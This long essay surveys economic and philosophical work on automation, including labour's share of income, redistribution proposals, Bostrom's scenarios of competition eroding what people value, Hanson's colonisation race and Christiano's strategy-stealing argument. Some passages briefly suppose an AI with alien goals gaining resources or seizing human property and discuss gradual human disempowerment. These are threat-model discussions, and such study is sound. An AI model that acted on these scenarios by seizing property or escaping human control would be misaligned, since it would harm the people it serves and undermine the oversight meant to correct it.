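Labour's share of income in the United States has been falling recently. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (International Business Times, December 2026) reported that employees' pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, which put the year on track to be the first below half since records began in 1929. Unemployment was still only 4.0 percent in November, according to *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (HRD America, December 2026).

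Labour's share of income has fallen, as all these models predict for an economy in which machines are replacing workers, but other causes can also lower it. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites the finding that much of the earlier rise in capital's share came from housing and from companies' power to raise prices, and describes the evidence on whether AI has displaced workers as mixed. Workers' total pay can also rise while their share falls. If output rises from $100 to $130 while labour's share drops from 50 to 45 percent, their total pay rises from $50 to $58.50.

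Low unemployment is even weaker evidence against the models, because most of them predict low wages rather than unemployment. In Hanson's model, anyone who wants a job can have one at the going wage, which may be very low. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) likewise assumes that everyone who loses a task finds another, so automation cannot cause unemployment in that model. Korinek and Stiglitz did expect some unemployment, either while workers look for new jobs or because employers keep wages above the market rate to seem fair. With unemployment at 4 percent, neither seems to be happening on a large scale yet.

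The figures show that the United States has not reached the later stage of Hanson's model, in which machines do most jobs and output doubles every 18 months. They cannot show whether it will, because the early stage of the model looks much like ordinary economic growth. Similarly, a statistician who studied only wages in year 3 of the worked example would find nothing wrong. The rent of a machine that could do the whole job would be more informative than either national figure, if enough such machines existed to have a market price.

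### Who would pay, and why

Most of the good outcomes in these models depend on property or transfers. The colleague with $1.6 million is rich only while somebody makes the companies pay her. The models contain no police, judges or armies, and their governments tax and redistribute without any motive of their own. In Sachs and Kotlikoff's model, for example, the government does what would make every generation better off.

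This gap is easier to see in a newer paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), where a single number, λ, determines how the earnings of AI labour are divided among households. If λ is 0, every household receives the same amount, and if it is 1, a household that is 10 percent richer than another receives 10 percent more. Markets or politics could set λ, but the model takes it as given, so it assumes an answer to the main political question of who receives these earnings.

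In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) expected full automation to bring ever-increasing inequality. They argued that the accumulation of wealth used to limit itself, because hammers lose value when there are too few people to use them, and that robots would remove this limit. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Dos Capital* that the forecast rests on unstated assumptions, including that the universe will continue to support humanity. His objection also applies to the optimistic forecasts, because owners can collect dividends only if they survive.

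Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compared ways of sharing the income. They expect almost all of it to go eventually to the owners of physical capital such as computers and robots, because software can be copied until all the hardware is in use. A tax on the use of AI models would therefore raise relatively little in the long run. They favour either a basic income funded by a tax on capital, or basic capital, which gives each person a stake in the machines. People must not be able to sell these stakes, or ownership would become concentrated again. Korinek and Stiglitz's reservation forbids sales for the same reason.

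Growiec and colleagues suspect that basic capital would be more durable than a tax, because a tax leaves the owners with the machines and a strong incentive to hide them or move them abroad. Both policies would work better with international agreement. Their analysis assumes that AI does not seize human property, and they write that their proposals would become irrelevant if it did.

None of this explains why a state would adopt or keep either policy. Korinek and Stiglitz offered a reason: while workers are a majority in a democracy, innovators should share the proceeds if they want to avoid a revolt against their machines. This argument holds as long as votes decide who governs, since people whose labour nobody needs would have only their votes to rely on.

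*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a direct replacement for workers' lost bargaining power. States would give each citizen a key to a portion of the country's computing power, which only that citizen could switch on or lease to others. People could then withhold their computing power much as workers now withhold their labour. This is better than a cash payment, which would give them nothing to withhold. But a government could cancel the keys and keep using the computers, whereas it cannot take a worker's skill and give it to someone else.

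## Bostrom's 2004 argument that competition could remove what people value

Nick Bostrom argued that if enhanced people, emulated minds and machines compete for long enough, the winners might be beings that enjoy nothing. The economy could then keep growing after everything that made wealth worth having had disappeared. The economists' models, by contrast, assume that whoever receives the income from machines will be able to enjoy it.

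### A slow ending

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one that could destroy all intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically limit its potential. He sorted these risks into four kinds. A bang is a sudden extinction. In a crunch, people survive but never develop much further. In a shriek, a technologically advanced civilisation arises but achieves only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable. In a whimper, such a civilisation arises and then gradually and irreversibly loses the things people value.

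Bostrom classed badly programmed superintelligence among the bangs and shrieks, so a whimper can happen without anyone making a mistake with a machine's goals. He thought two whimpers had a significant probability. One was destruction by aliens, which he was content to leave to future generations. The other was evolution eroding humanity's core values, which he wanted people to consider in their long-term planning straight away because it might be impossible to stop once it had begun.

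An appendix to *Existential Risks* outlined the argument in eleven steps. Bostrom circulated a draft of the full paper in May 2001. When he announced the finished version on the mailing list SL4 in October 2004, he described it as an essay that had been lying around half-written.

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) challenged what he called the Panglossian view, that people can trust evolution to keep producing good results because it has done so until now. He replied that the past results may have been luck. If life dies out on 999 of every 1,000 planets before anyone evolves who can wonder about it, everyone who does wonder will live on one of the remaining planets and see a long record of progress. He also argued that progress could stop even if it was not due to luck.

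### Outsourcing the mind

In the first of Bostrom's two scenarios, people have copied their minds onto computers, and engineers have learned to separate a mind into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily and earn more, so the standard spreads. An emulation no longer has to know arithmetic, because she can buy time from a company called Arithmetic-Modules Inc. She can also hire a language module to put her thoughts into words, and an executive module to scan her goals and manage her assets to fulfil them as well as possible.

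All these modules obey their clients, and the executive module is more reliable than Christiano's well-meaning assistant because it can read its client's goals directly. If she wants to stay conscious and spend her evenings singing, it will presumably arrange that, but singing takes up computer time that a rival could use productively. Bostrom compared emulations who keep doing their own thinking to hobbyists who grow their own vegetables or knit their own cardigans. They would be less efficient than emulations who outsource more, and would gradually lose out to them. Selection therefore acts on what the clients want, and the modules will serve a client faithfully even if she outsources so much that she ceases to exist.

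In Bostrom's scenario, there may eventually be no conscious clients left. Society would be full of structures more intricate and intelligent than anything alive today, but it would contain no beings with welfare, and he called it, in a sense, uninhabited. He worried that these machines would not be conscious. He did not object to machines replacing biological humans, since he thought a conscious mind on a silicon chip would matter just as much as a biological one.

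The scenario depends on two assumptions about efficiency, one of which is that the best arrangement of modules looks nothing like a human mind. Bostrom admitted that this could be wrong, since a mathematics module might work well only with language and executive modules made to fit it. Competition would then preserve something like a whole person. He saw no compelling reason to count on this, because brains evolved under limits that computers do not share, such as the difficulty of sending large amounts of information between heads.

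The other assumption is that consciousness puts a mind at a disadvantage. On SL4, Jeff Medina doubted that a mind gains anything by getting rid of it, and pointed out that blind people are no fitter than sighted ones. Michael Wilson (2004) replied that human subjective experience comes with irrational judgement and poor insight into one's own thinking, so a mind designed without it would reach its goals more efficiently. Medina's comparison is weak because blind people lose information and an unconscious module need not. But Wilson did not show that subjective experience requires bad judgement, and if it doesn't, engineers could remove the bad judgement and keep the experience.

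### Endless work

In the second scenario, the workers stay conscious but have nothing to enjoy. Bostrom listed things people do for their own sake, including humour, love, games, dancing, friendship and sport. People like these things because liking them helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. In a different economy, the most successful worker might be one who works non-stop at drab, repetitive tasks to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

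Hanson had expected hard-working emulations to keep any holidays that paid for themselves. Bostrom considered the case where holidays do not pay for themselves, and thought that a world of workers without holidays would be radically impoverished even if the workers were conscious.

### A temporary imbalance

Both scenarios look far-fetched because most people in rich countries have the time and money for hobbies, but Bostrom thought this comfort might be temporary. People who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate sperm or eggs at every opportunity. Hardly anyone does, because human desires evolved before sperm banks existed. This lack of interest and the slowness of human reproduction have let average income rise.

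Bostrom, citing Hanson, argued that emulations could copy themselves until incomes fell to subsistence, and that a government that promised every copy a minimum income would soon be bankrupt. He was more concerned that poor emulations could not afford hobbies. A rich emulation who spent a tenth of her income on music would be only slightly less rich, but one who earned just enough to keep running would need all her income for that.

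But poverty alone doesn't get rid of music. People in the Stone Age were poor, and they seem to have danced and told jokes. Biologists often explain such behaviour as a signal that is hard to fake. Only a healthy peacock can grow a huge tail, so peahens prefer males that have one. If future minds also needed to show off, they might keep writing poetry for the same reason.

Bostrom gave three reasons for doubting this. First, many displays in nature exist to attract mates, but emulations would reproduce by copying. Second, future minds might have more efficient ways to prove their quality. A bank already checks a customer's wealth by looking at statements rather than at the customer's watch, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would not need poetry as evidence of its intelligence. Third, some displays are worthless in themselves, so a future full of signals might be ugly rather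 than beautiful. At their potlatch ceremonies, for example, Kwakiutl chiefs competed by destroying large amounts of their own wealth in public.

These doubts apply only to play as a form of display. Play might also help minds learn or have new ideas, and competition would then preserve it for the same reason it would preserve Hanson's holidays. Bostrom answered in 2002 that play was presumably useful to human ancestors in some such way, but that nothing guarantees it will be useful to whatever comes next.

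### Extinction or a shrinking share

Bostrom called agents "eudaemonic" if they keep their consciousness and their hobbies. He distinguished two ways others could outcompete them. Eudaemonic agents might lose their resources and die out, or they might survive, perhaps without declining in number, while their share of the world's wealth kept falling.

The two outcomes can look very different to the agents. Suppose that eudaemonic agents start with 99 percent of all wealth and increase it by 2 percent a year, because they spend the rest of their income on enjoying themselves. Their rivals start with the other 1 percent and increase it by 5 percent a year. After about 160 years the two groups are equally rich. After 500 years the eudaemonic agents own only about 1/20,000 of all wealth, but they are about 20,000 times as rich as at the start.

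Bostrom still called this outcome a disaster, because the rivals would take up space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents could have put to better use. In 2002 he had written more cautiously that a shrinking share might or might not count as a whimper, depending on how much potential was lost. The earlier view seems more consistent with the rest of the 2004 paper, which says that the aim should be to maximise the total resources of eudaemonic agents, and that unconscious robots owning property could in theory help with this if they made the total grow enough. By that standard, a falling share is bad only if the eudaemonic agents could otherwise have had more.

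### Why property might not protect them

An economist might say that no special protection is needed. People who value a pleasant life can buy one, and governments don't usually tax investment to make people spend more on fun. In the example above, the eudaemonic agents do very well just by owning things. Bostrom gave three reasons why ownership might not be enough.

The first is that nobody enforces property rights perfectly. Agents who care only about growth might become powerful enough to rob the others, in one coup or a series of small thefts. They might also get governments to pass laws that unfairly favour them. Eudaemonic agents could steal too, but Bostrom expected them to be less productive and therefore to lose more than they took. Much of the universe also has no owner yet. Even if property rights were perfectly enforced, the fastest-growing agents would probably reach it first.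 Hanson had analysed this outcome in a 1998 paper on races to colonise space.

Second, the eudaemonic agents' own values might drift. Suppose that in each generation 1 percent of them lose interest in everything but growth, and that nobody changes in the other direction. After 100 generations 37 percent would still be eudaemonic, and after 500 fewer than 1 percent would be. Bostrom suggested a possible safeguard that he called a safety pact. Before altering its mind, an emulation would copy itself and authorize the copy to undo the alteration if the copy disapproved of the result. This might work for deliberate alterations, but it would be harder to apply to the gradual effects of growing up, learning or meeting other people.

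The third reason is free riding. A million people may all want happy, playful minds to exist in the distant future, but each knows that one contribution will make hardly any difference. If everyone spends the money on something else, the eudaemonic type dies out, although everyone would have preferred to pay into a conservation fund. This reason applies to people who care about the distant future in general, but an emulation who expects to be alive in a million years has a private reason to save.

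The first reason is most relevant to the economists' question of who would make the companies pay. It also partly anticipates Kulveit and colleagues' account of companies shaping policy, but Bostrom mentioned unfair laws in only half a sentence and, unlike Kulveit and colleagues, did not explain why governments would give in.

### Changing what pays

If evolution is heading toward either scenario, Bostrom saw only two ways to avoid it. One is to prevent agents who care only about growth from arising. Careful copying could eliminate random errors, but new characters would still emerge as minds learned, matured and exchanged modules. Preventing that might require a completely static society, which Bostrom thought undesirable in itself. Besides, some people alive now would gladly give up leisure to get ahead, and their copies would multiply. Sebastian Hagen supported this point in a discussion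 on SL4, writing that turning into an all-work-and-no-fun mind might be among the first things to do after uploading.

The other way is to change which agents do best. Bostrom thought a ban on outsourcing would be expensive, because outsourcing would be the most efficient way to do many jobs. He preferred to tax it and to subsidise eudaemonic minds, so that people would outsource only where it brought the greatest returns.

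Suppose that two emulations each own $1 million and earn $100,000 a year from it. One spends $20,000 on music and reinvests $80,000. The other has no interests and reinvests everything, so her wealth grows faster. If the government takes $10,000 from her and gives it to the musician, each of them reinvests $90,000, and the musician no longer falls behind. Bostrom denied that such a policy would be helping the weak, because laws and customs always help determine who succeeds. In his view, a society that taxed outsourcing would merely be choosing different conditions for success.

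### Why Bostrom wanted a singleton

Under the tax, the two emulations' wealth grows by 9 percent a year, while a neighbouring state where everyone reinvests everything grows by 10 percent. If the two states start out equal, the neighbour is almost ten times as rich after 250 years. Selection among states has replaced selection among individuals, and the state with the musicians must eventually drop its policy, lose its influence or disappear. This might not take long, because emulations can reproduce very quickly. A state that foresaw this might even abolish the subsidy before the competition began.

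Bostrom concluded that only a singleton could control evolution, because it would have no outside competitors. It would also have to stop rivals from developing inside its borders, perhaps by banning the most dangerous kinds of agent, but it could otherwise leave most people alone. He thought better surveillance, lie detection, or a series of disasters that made the drawbacks of a divided world obvious might help bring one about. He also noted that political units had tended to grow larger over history, a trend that would end in a singleton.

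### Bostrom's own doubts

Bostrom argued that if evolution leads to either scenario, a singleton is the only remedy. He did not claim that it would lead there, and he said there was no strong reason to believe or disbelieve that it would. Someone who expects whole, playful minds to be the most productive can accept the rest of the argument and still not want a singleton.

He also considered what would happen if property rights broke down and the agents fought over resources. He thought the less efficient type might survive, unlike the weaker of two plants competing for the same soil, which usually dies out, because agents can form alliances. He saw no reason why all the eudaemonic agents should be on one side and all their rivals on the other. If minds could commit themselves permanently and prove it, perhaps by letting others scan them, each side would bargain for supporters before the war.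 Some eudaemonic agents would join the side that eventually won, and their allies' commitments would prevent them from turning on the eudaemonic agents afterwards.

This weakens the claim that the less efficient type must lose. Bostrom still thought this approach was a costly and risky way to reach safety. He also pointed out that the winning alliance would itself be a kind of singleton, so there would again be only one power.

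Bostrom's last doubt about the remedy was that a singleton might reduce some risks but increase others, including the risk of a permanent, oppressive world government. In the terms of the 2002 paper, a world government that stopped progress would be a crunch, and one that imposed its own narrow ideals on an advanced civilisation would be a shriek. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) added that surveillance might make a singleton immune to revolt. This is awkward because he also thought surveillance could help create a singleton. He did not try to work out which risk was greater, and he treated the question of what policies to support now as separate.

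### Objections to the remedy

Guive Assadi's paper *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* (2025) gives a historical example of the kind of process Bostrom feared. Early farmers ate worse and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers, but farmland fed more people, so farmers usually won when the two groups fought over land. The change happened nearly everywhere, though hardly anyone would have chosen it. The example shows that competition can make life worse for thousands of years, but not that it removes everything people value, since farmers also sang and played games.

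Assadi says two other things could in principle hold back competition without a world government. One is strong cooperation among independent powers. In the 1970s, for example, the fishers of Alanya, Turkey, prevented overfishing by dividing the water into numbered spots, drawing lots for them and moving along one spot each day. They enforced the system themselves. The other is a strong advantage for defenders. Some hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life because farmers could not reach them by sea.

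The disagreement about cooperation is partly about what counts as a singleton. Bostrom counted even a stable alliance of leading powers as one, so he could say the fishers had set up a very small singleton. The islanders are a better counterexample. They had no agreement or common government with the farmers, but they could ignore the farmers' success as long as the sea was wide enough. If future technology made territory much easier to defend than to conquer, a society of musicians could likewise let its neighbours grow, although the neighbours would still take whatever nobody owned.

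Assadi also shows how to turn the argument into a rough probability, assuming that only the three safeguards could hold competition back. If someone thinks each safeguard has an even chance of failing, given that the ones before it have failed, they should put the chance of a future that nobody chose at one in eight or more, leaving aside extinction. Assadi does not recommend particular numbers or say how bad such a future would be, and warns that trying to prevent it could create risks of its own.

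Other critics thought a singleton would fail. Kaj Sotala's 2012 essay *Technology will destroy human nature* compares Bostrom's scenarios to an experiment by the biologist Sol Spiegelman, who gave strands of viral RNA all the materials they needed to copy themselves. The strands no longer had to do anything else, and the ones that copied fastest took over. After 74 generations, a strand of 4,500 units had shrunk to 220. Sotala expected technology to free minds from their old constraints in the same way, and doubted that a singleton or anything else would prevent it. But the essay offers no argument against the singleton in particular, and the comparison leaves out the ability to make laws against such changes, which Bostrom was counting on and RNA lacks.

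In a 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith agreed that the problem would remain even if engineers could make AI systems do exactly what people want. He distinguished two versions of it. In an arms race, every side would prefer smaller arsenals and so has a reason to sign a treaty. But some rivals, whom Carlsmith compared to locusts, might value growth for its own sake and so have no reason to sign a treaty to slow down.

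Bostrom's scenarios contain both kinds of rival. At first, most of the overworked emulations would presumably like holidays and would accept a rule that gave them to everyone. After long selection, the survivors may not want holidays, and only force would restrain them. An agreement would therefore be much easier to reach early, which fits Bostrom's suggestion in 2002 that the only feasible way to avoid a whimper might be to prevent the process from starting. A different objection is that a singleton may not be the only way to keep one's values, because patient agents could compete as hard as anyone now and enjoy the proceeds later.

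Some people do not regard the change as a loss, or at least accept it. In the blog post *Earth: A Status Report*, Hanson wrote that he accepted that his descendants would go on competing, and that evolution would change them, "including as needed their values". Bostrom had already answered those who think that the fitter type deserves to win. If a plague killed every mammal, he wrote, the germs would have proved fitter, but nobody would call that a good result. This is a fair reply, but it is less effective against Hanson, who may care about his descendants whatever they are like and would have no such feelings about germs.

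### Later versions

Bostrom kept the conclusion about the singleton when he republished the paper in 2009. *The Future of Humanity*, from the same year, makes only the weaker claim that a singleton could control the direction of evolution. Bostrom improved his classification of the risks in *The concept of existential risk* (2011) and returned to the two scenarios in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Deep Utopia* assumes that the technology is governed well, so it does not address whether competition would allow this.

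## Whether patient owners can keep their values under competition

In Bostrom's argument, an emulation who spends part of her income on music falls behind because she spends it now. She could instead reinvest everything, grow as fast as a rival with no interests, and buy her music when the competition is over. If owners can do this, selection need not remove what they care about, though they may have to wait a very long time for it. The idea came partly from a debate about settling space, where the wait could last billions of years.

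### A race with no property rights

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) asked how an advanced civilisation would behave as it spread between the stars, and whether this could explain why astronomers see no sign of one. In his model, colonists send a "seed" to an "oasis", such as a star. The seed grows into a colony, which launches more seeds towards oases further out. Many seeds break down or hit dust on the way. Nobody enforces a claim to an empty oasis, so the first to arrive gets it.

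The number of seeds from one colony that survive the journey is, on average,

*G* = *R* / (*C* × *A*)

*R* is the resources the colony can put into seeds, *C* is the resources each seed requires, and *A* is the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive. A colony that puts 1,000 units into seeds, each requiring 1 unit and having a one in a hundred chance of surviving, has ten surviving offspring.

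That colony produces more surviving seeds than it needs to continue its line, so it could launch earlier, before it has gathered so much, or send its seeds faster and lose more of them. As long as more than one survives, its line continues and is now ahead of everyone else's. Eventually some colony does this, and its descendants become the new front. The front stops speeding up only when *G* has fallen to 1, because each colony then just replaces itself and can't lose any more seeds to gain speed.

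A colony at the front that spent a tenth of its resources on concert halls would then leave 0.9 offspring instead of 1. After 50 generations, its line would have shrunk to about half a percent of its original size. The survivors would be colonists who spend everything on expansion. Hanson compared them to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

The paper doesn't estimate how much of the total would burn. Most of it might survive, because stars give out their light too slowly to be much use to colonists in a hurry. Extra speed also takes more and more energy to save less and less time as ships approach the speed of light. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent of light speed takes about three and a half times the energy and saves nine years on a journey of 1,000 light-years. Going on to 99.99 percent more than triples the energy again and saves less than one year. But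 colonists could use the energy to send more ships instead, so this doesn't show that the race would consume little.

Hanson's result needs colonists who differ in their values and pass them on, colonies that act independently, and enough generations for selection to work. *Space races*, a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, questions the last condition. Hanson's colonists make short hops and so go through many generations, whereas long-range launches would involve only a few. Colonists who cross 100,000 light-years in hops of 10 light-years go through 10,000 generations. A lineage that loses a tenth of a percent with each hop would almost disappear by the end, but it would lose only a tenth of a percent in total if it made the crossing in one hop.

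### Compete first, spend later

Ten years later, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson 2008) was less bleak about the region behind the colonization front. If colonists occasionally held back a tiny fraction of their resources at oases far behind the front, selection against doing so would be weak. Those who stayed could fill the abandoned region and turn it from "dead and empty to lively and full". Hanson gave his full set of assumptions at least a 5 percent chance of applying well to at least 5 percent of our descendants, so neither version was a confident forecast.

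In 2012 Carl Shulman took the idea further by imagining a race between Eudaimonians, who want to create happy lives, and Locusts, who want only to expand. The Eudaimonians can do exactly what the Locusts do until they reach the most distant galaxies they can settle, and only then start creating happy lives. Because their probes need advanced AI and enormous stores of data anyway, Shulman guessed that an extra instruction about what to do at the end might slow them by a trillionth. They would then be a hundredth of a light-year behind after the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, and chance meteorite impacts could set either side back by more than that.

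The expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, so the race to settle them will end. If it went on forever, even a small disadvantage would eventually be too much for the Eudaimonians. But they would have no reason to use up the last galaxies to expand faster, because no others would be within reach.

*Why might the future be good?* (Christiano 2013) argues that competition need not favour selfish values. Someone who wants a universe full of happy people and someone who wants a universe full of copies of himself both need resources first, so both have reason to gather and defend them. Christiano thought evolution appears to favour selfishness because animals cannot plan for distant goals and people cannot choose what their children will value. A charitable foundation has the same difficulty, since each new member of staff brings different values. An owner who could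 specify what successors want would avoid this difficulty.

In a simple example, two owners each start with $1 million and earn 5 percent a year. One spends 1 percent of her wealth each year on what she values, and the other spends nothing.

| After 100 years | Spends 1% a year | Waits |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth | $48 million | $131 million |
| Spent so far | $12.5 million | $0 |
| Share of their combined wealth | 27% | 73% |

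The first owner began with half of the combined wealth and now has 27 percent. If she kept spending at the same rate, her share would be less than 1 percent after 500 years. If she had waited too, she would still have half. The rate of return doesn't affect these shares, because both owners earn the same.

However, waiting preserves only some values. Christiano expected selection to favour patience, so the most influential people in a thousand years would be those who care today about what happens then. People's wishes for their own near future would gradually lose influence. Christiano was fairly optimistic about this because he expected people's long-term wishes to look much like their stated moral views. But Bostrom's overworked emulations have no holidays while they wait, and many may not survive the wait.

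### Values that do not drift

The waiting owner keeps half only if the fund still serves the same purpose at the end. Over a century, a 1 percent chance each year of permanently losing that purpose would, on average, reduce the money left for it by as much as spending 1 percent a year, but the spender would get $12.5 million worth of music.

Controllable machines make it easier in some ways for patient owners to keep their values. A machine can compare copies of its instructions and correct errors, so a probe could carry the same orders for a very long time with almost no risk of random changes. It could also wait without being tempted to spend, unlike most people who inherit money.

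The owner's values are harder to keep constant. If she changes her mind, or her heirs never cared for music, a controllable machine will serve the new wishes. She could forbid any change to its instructions, but then it would be like Williamson's humanoids, which kept following Sledge's old directive when he wanted to correct it. An owner therefore has to choose between a machine that will act on her later mistakes and one that won't let her correct earlier ones. Bostrom's safety pact, which lets an earlier copy of a mind undo later changes, is one attempt at a compromise.

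### Agents that compete as well as any others

Christiano returned to the subject in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, published in September 2019. Suppose an AI with alien goals controls 1 percent of the world's resources and humans control the rest. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor had argued that if the humans form 99 groups, each as good as the AI at gaining influence, by symmetry each group should end up with as much as the AI, so humans would keep 99 percent of the influence over the future. The assumption is that for any strategy the AI can use, a group of humans of similar size has one that works about as well.

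Obedient machines aren't enough to let patient owners keep their values under competition. In the comments on Christiano's post, the programmer Wei Dai objected that a machine that respects its user's mistakes will do worse than one that pursues a goal with all its ability. An owner who insists on approving every trade may lose to a fund that makes a thousand trades in the time she takes to review one. Christiano answered that the owner need only ask for something like flexible influence that she can use later, and leave the choice of trades to the machine. This makes her more competitive, but she then has to trust decisions she may be unable to judge, much as in Kaczynski's account of people coming to depend on machines.

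Christiano also worried that people might hand their resources to a badly aligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time, and Taylor's symmetry argument would not help people who did this.

In his 2025 talk, Carlsmith distinguished labour, the values that direct it, and whatever those values are about. A parent who hires a guard for her children supplies the values, while the guard supplies the labour. People could likewise become useless as workers and still have excellent machines working for what they care about. Carlsmith listed several reasons why their values might lose anyway:

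- A rival may be willing to lie or steal when they are not.
- They may have to protect frail human bodies, which a rival doesn't have.
- The most competitive methods may involve suffering, which they would not want to cause.
- A rival that does not care what its successors value saves the cost of controlling them.

The third problem is especially awkward for the plan of competing first. If the fastest probes or cheapest workers suffer, a Eudaimonian has to either create that suffering for as long as the race lasts or accept being slower. She might still judge the eventual happiness worth it, but because of her values she has already accepted a loss that the Locusts do not face.

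Carlsmith suggested that disadvantages of this kind are the clearest way to understand why papers on gradual disempowerment describe the future as frightening even when alignment works. This explains only part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument. They were also concerned with people who lose their influence over institutions, and such people may have no capital to invest patiently.

### Property that lasts until the end

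Waiting makes an owner a richer target, so it depends more on secure property than spending does. Bostrom's three reasons for doubting that ownership would protect people also apply to patient owners. Whether they can keep their wealth depends on whether defending it takes fewer resources than seizing it. Controllable machines don't settle this, because both owners and thieves can use them.

Patient owners in space might be able to keep their values if defence is easier than attack there. Hanson assumed in 2008 that even a moderately developed oasis could hold off invaders with far fewer resources than the invaders would need, although long-range weapons might still destroy it. A reader who commented on Carlsmith's talk gave about an 80 percent chance that defence has the advantage in most respects, and estimated that leaving locusts entirely unrestrained might therefore lose about 20 percent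 of the future's value. Carlsmith was surprised by how confidently people make such claims about space warfare. Owners on Earth usually depend on courts and police for protection, rather than on distance.

A patient owner also has to own enough to begin with. If food and housing cost $20,000 a year and capital earns 5 percent, a person with no other income needs $400,000 just to keep her wealth from shrinking. She would have nothing left to reinvest, so her share of total wealth would still fall towards zero however patient she was. The same expense would take a negligible part of a billionaire's returns. The advice to compete now and spend later is useless to anyone below the $400,000 threshold, which would rise if machines drove up the price of land, as Moravec expected.

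### An end to the race

After 100 years of waiting, the owner in the example may decide to start spending 1 percent a year. If her rival keeps reinvesting, her share will fall from 50 to 27 percent over the next century, so waiting has only postponed the loss she would have had by spending from the start. She can still enjoy a great deal, since she is much richer than when she began, but she can keep both her share and her music only if the competition stops.

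In Shulman's discussion of galaxies, competition ends once owners have claimed everything within reach and can defend it, because a faster rival then has nothing more to win. Competition in an economy on Earth has no equally obvious end, since new inventions and new territory in space could keep making it worthwhile to invest a little longer. An owner who misjudges the end and stops investing too early loses ground to one who stops later.

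Machines do not end the race, and they may make it more expensive. In a standard economic model of a contest, two equal rivals compete for a prize worth $100, and each wins a share equal to its share of the total spending. Each does best by spending $25. If one spends $30 while the other spends $25, it wins about $54.50 and keeps about $24.50, less than the $25 it would have kept by matching its rival. When both spend $25, they split the prize equally but together waste half its value. Both keep their values and their shares, but they have much less left to spend on those values.

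The rivals could agree to spend less, and obedient machines might help them keep the agreement if each side could inspect the instructions the other gave its machines. Hanson thought in 2008 that such an agreement could be enforced in space only for a limited time. While the economy near Earth is still growing fast, later and better ships from there can overtake anyone who breaks the agreement. Once growth slows and enough independent colonists are far away, nobody can catch those who break it.

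### If the locusts win

How much would be lost depends on what would survive competition. Carlsmith noted that successful locusts would probably have to be highly intelligent, because they would need to build spaceships and solve new problems. If any mind that can model itself and the world is conscious, their civilisation would have plenty of consciousness. He was less hopeful that they would feel pleasure, and he doubted that they would be kind to the weak.

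Millidge argued in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop, San Diego* (December 2025) that human values are not arbitrary, because they evolved through the same Malthusian competition that produced the complexity of life. This makes it less surprising that competitors might hold values such as cooperation. But human values evolved in competition between animals that raised children and could not copy their minds. Friendship might survive among machines that need allies, whereas a fondness for children would have to survive without the conditions that made it useful.

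## The multipolar chapter of Superintelligence, 2014

Most of *Superintelligence* concerns a single machine that becomes far more capable than people and then decides the future alone. Chapter 11 covers the multipolar case, in which several such powers arrive at about the same time and have to compete. Bostrom included it because some people hoped that a balance of power would keep the machines in check, and because a multipolar outcome might come about without anyone planning it.

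The chapter begins with an economy based heavily on Hanson's work. Machine workers are cheap to copy and do almost every job better than people and for less money. They arrive fairly quickly, governments regulate very little, and the law protects property. Bostrom explained in a note that this case was the easiest to analyse with ordinary economics, and that he did not necessarily think it likely or desirable.

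### What happened to the horses

Like earlier forecasters, Bostrom compared workers with horses, which became more useful with better equipment until engines replaced them. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and 2 million by the early 1950s. Owners sold many of the surplus horses to meatpackers, who turned them into dog food, leather and glue. Technology has mostly raised human wages so far, but Bostrom thought it could replace people in the same way and push wages below what a person needs to live.

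The economist Wassily Leontief had compared human workers to horses in 1966, according to *learning more from horse employment history*. The essay adds that horses had lost whole lines of work before, most obviously to the railways, but people had always found new tasks for them. Even a tractor sales booklet from 1915 said that "some horses will always have to be kept". This long record of new tasks did not protect horses once engines could do nearly everything they did, so the similar record for human workers is weaker evidence than it looks.

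The number of American horses later recovered to almost 10 million because people had become rich enough to ride for pleasure. Bostrom suggested that rich customers might likewise pay extra for human athletes, artists, lovers or leaders. A concert audience might want to know that the pianist consciously hears the music. Some people might refuse even a conscious machine pianist, much as others refuse food that breaks a religious rule. He admitted that demand for real horses would probably fall further if somebody sold a mechanical horse that ate hay and felt and smelled the same.

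The economist Tyler Cowen, whom *Superintelligence 17* quotes, was more hopeful. He expected that machines would always complement somebody's work. People who worked well with them would become very rich and would hire others as something like personal servants. Cowen's example was a doctor whose real job is to persuade and encourage patients. Such jobs are fairly close to those of the riding horses in Bostrom's account, since both last only as long as rich people keep liking the service.

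### Owners and people who own nothing

Unlike horses, people can own capital. Bostrom put the share of the world's income that goes to owners of capital at roughly 30 percent, with workers receiving the remaining 70 percent. If machines count as capital and replace all the workers, the owners' share rises to nearly 100 percent. If total income also grows a hundredfold, owners receive almost $10,000 for every $30 they received before, while wages practically disappear. If people still own the capital, humanity as a whole is enormously rich.

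Even a small investment could become a fortune, but many people have nothing to invest. Bostrom noted that 30 percent of people in the rich countries of Denmark and Sweden reported owing more than they owned. Many were young, middle-class people with student loans or credit card debt. Some people without savings might benefit from a pension fund, but many European pension schemes have no fund and pay retired people from current workers' contributions, which could stop if the jobs disappeared. Others might receive charity from the newly rich, who could easily give sums that would seem large to anyone else.

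Governments could also pay everyone a pension. At $90,000 a year for 7 billion people, this would have cost $630 trillion a year, about ten times the world's annual output when Bostrom was writing. But output grew about nineteenfold during the twentieth century. If it grew at that pace for two more centuries and the population didn't grow, the pensions would cost about 3 percent of output. Superintelligent machines might produce that growth much sooner.

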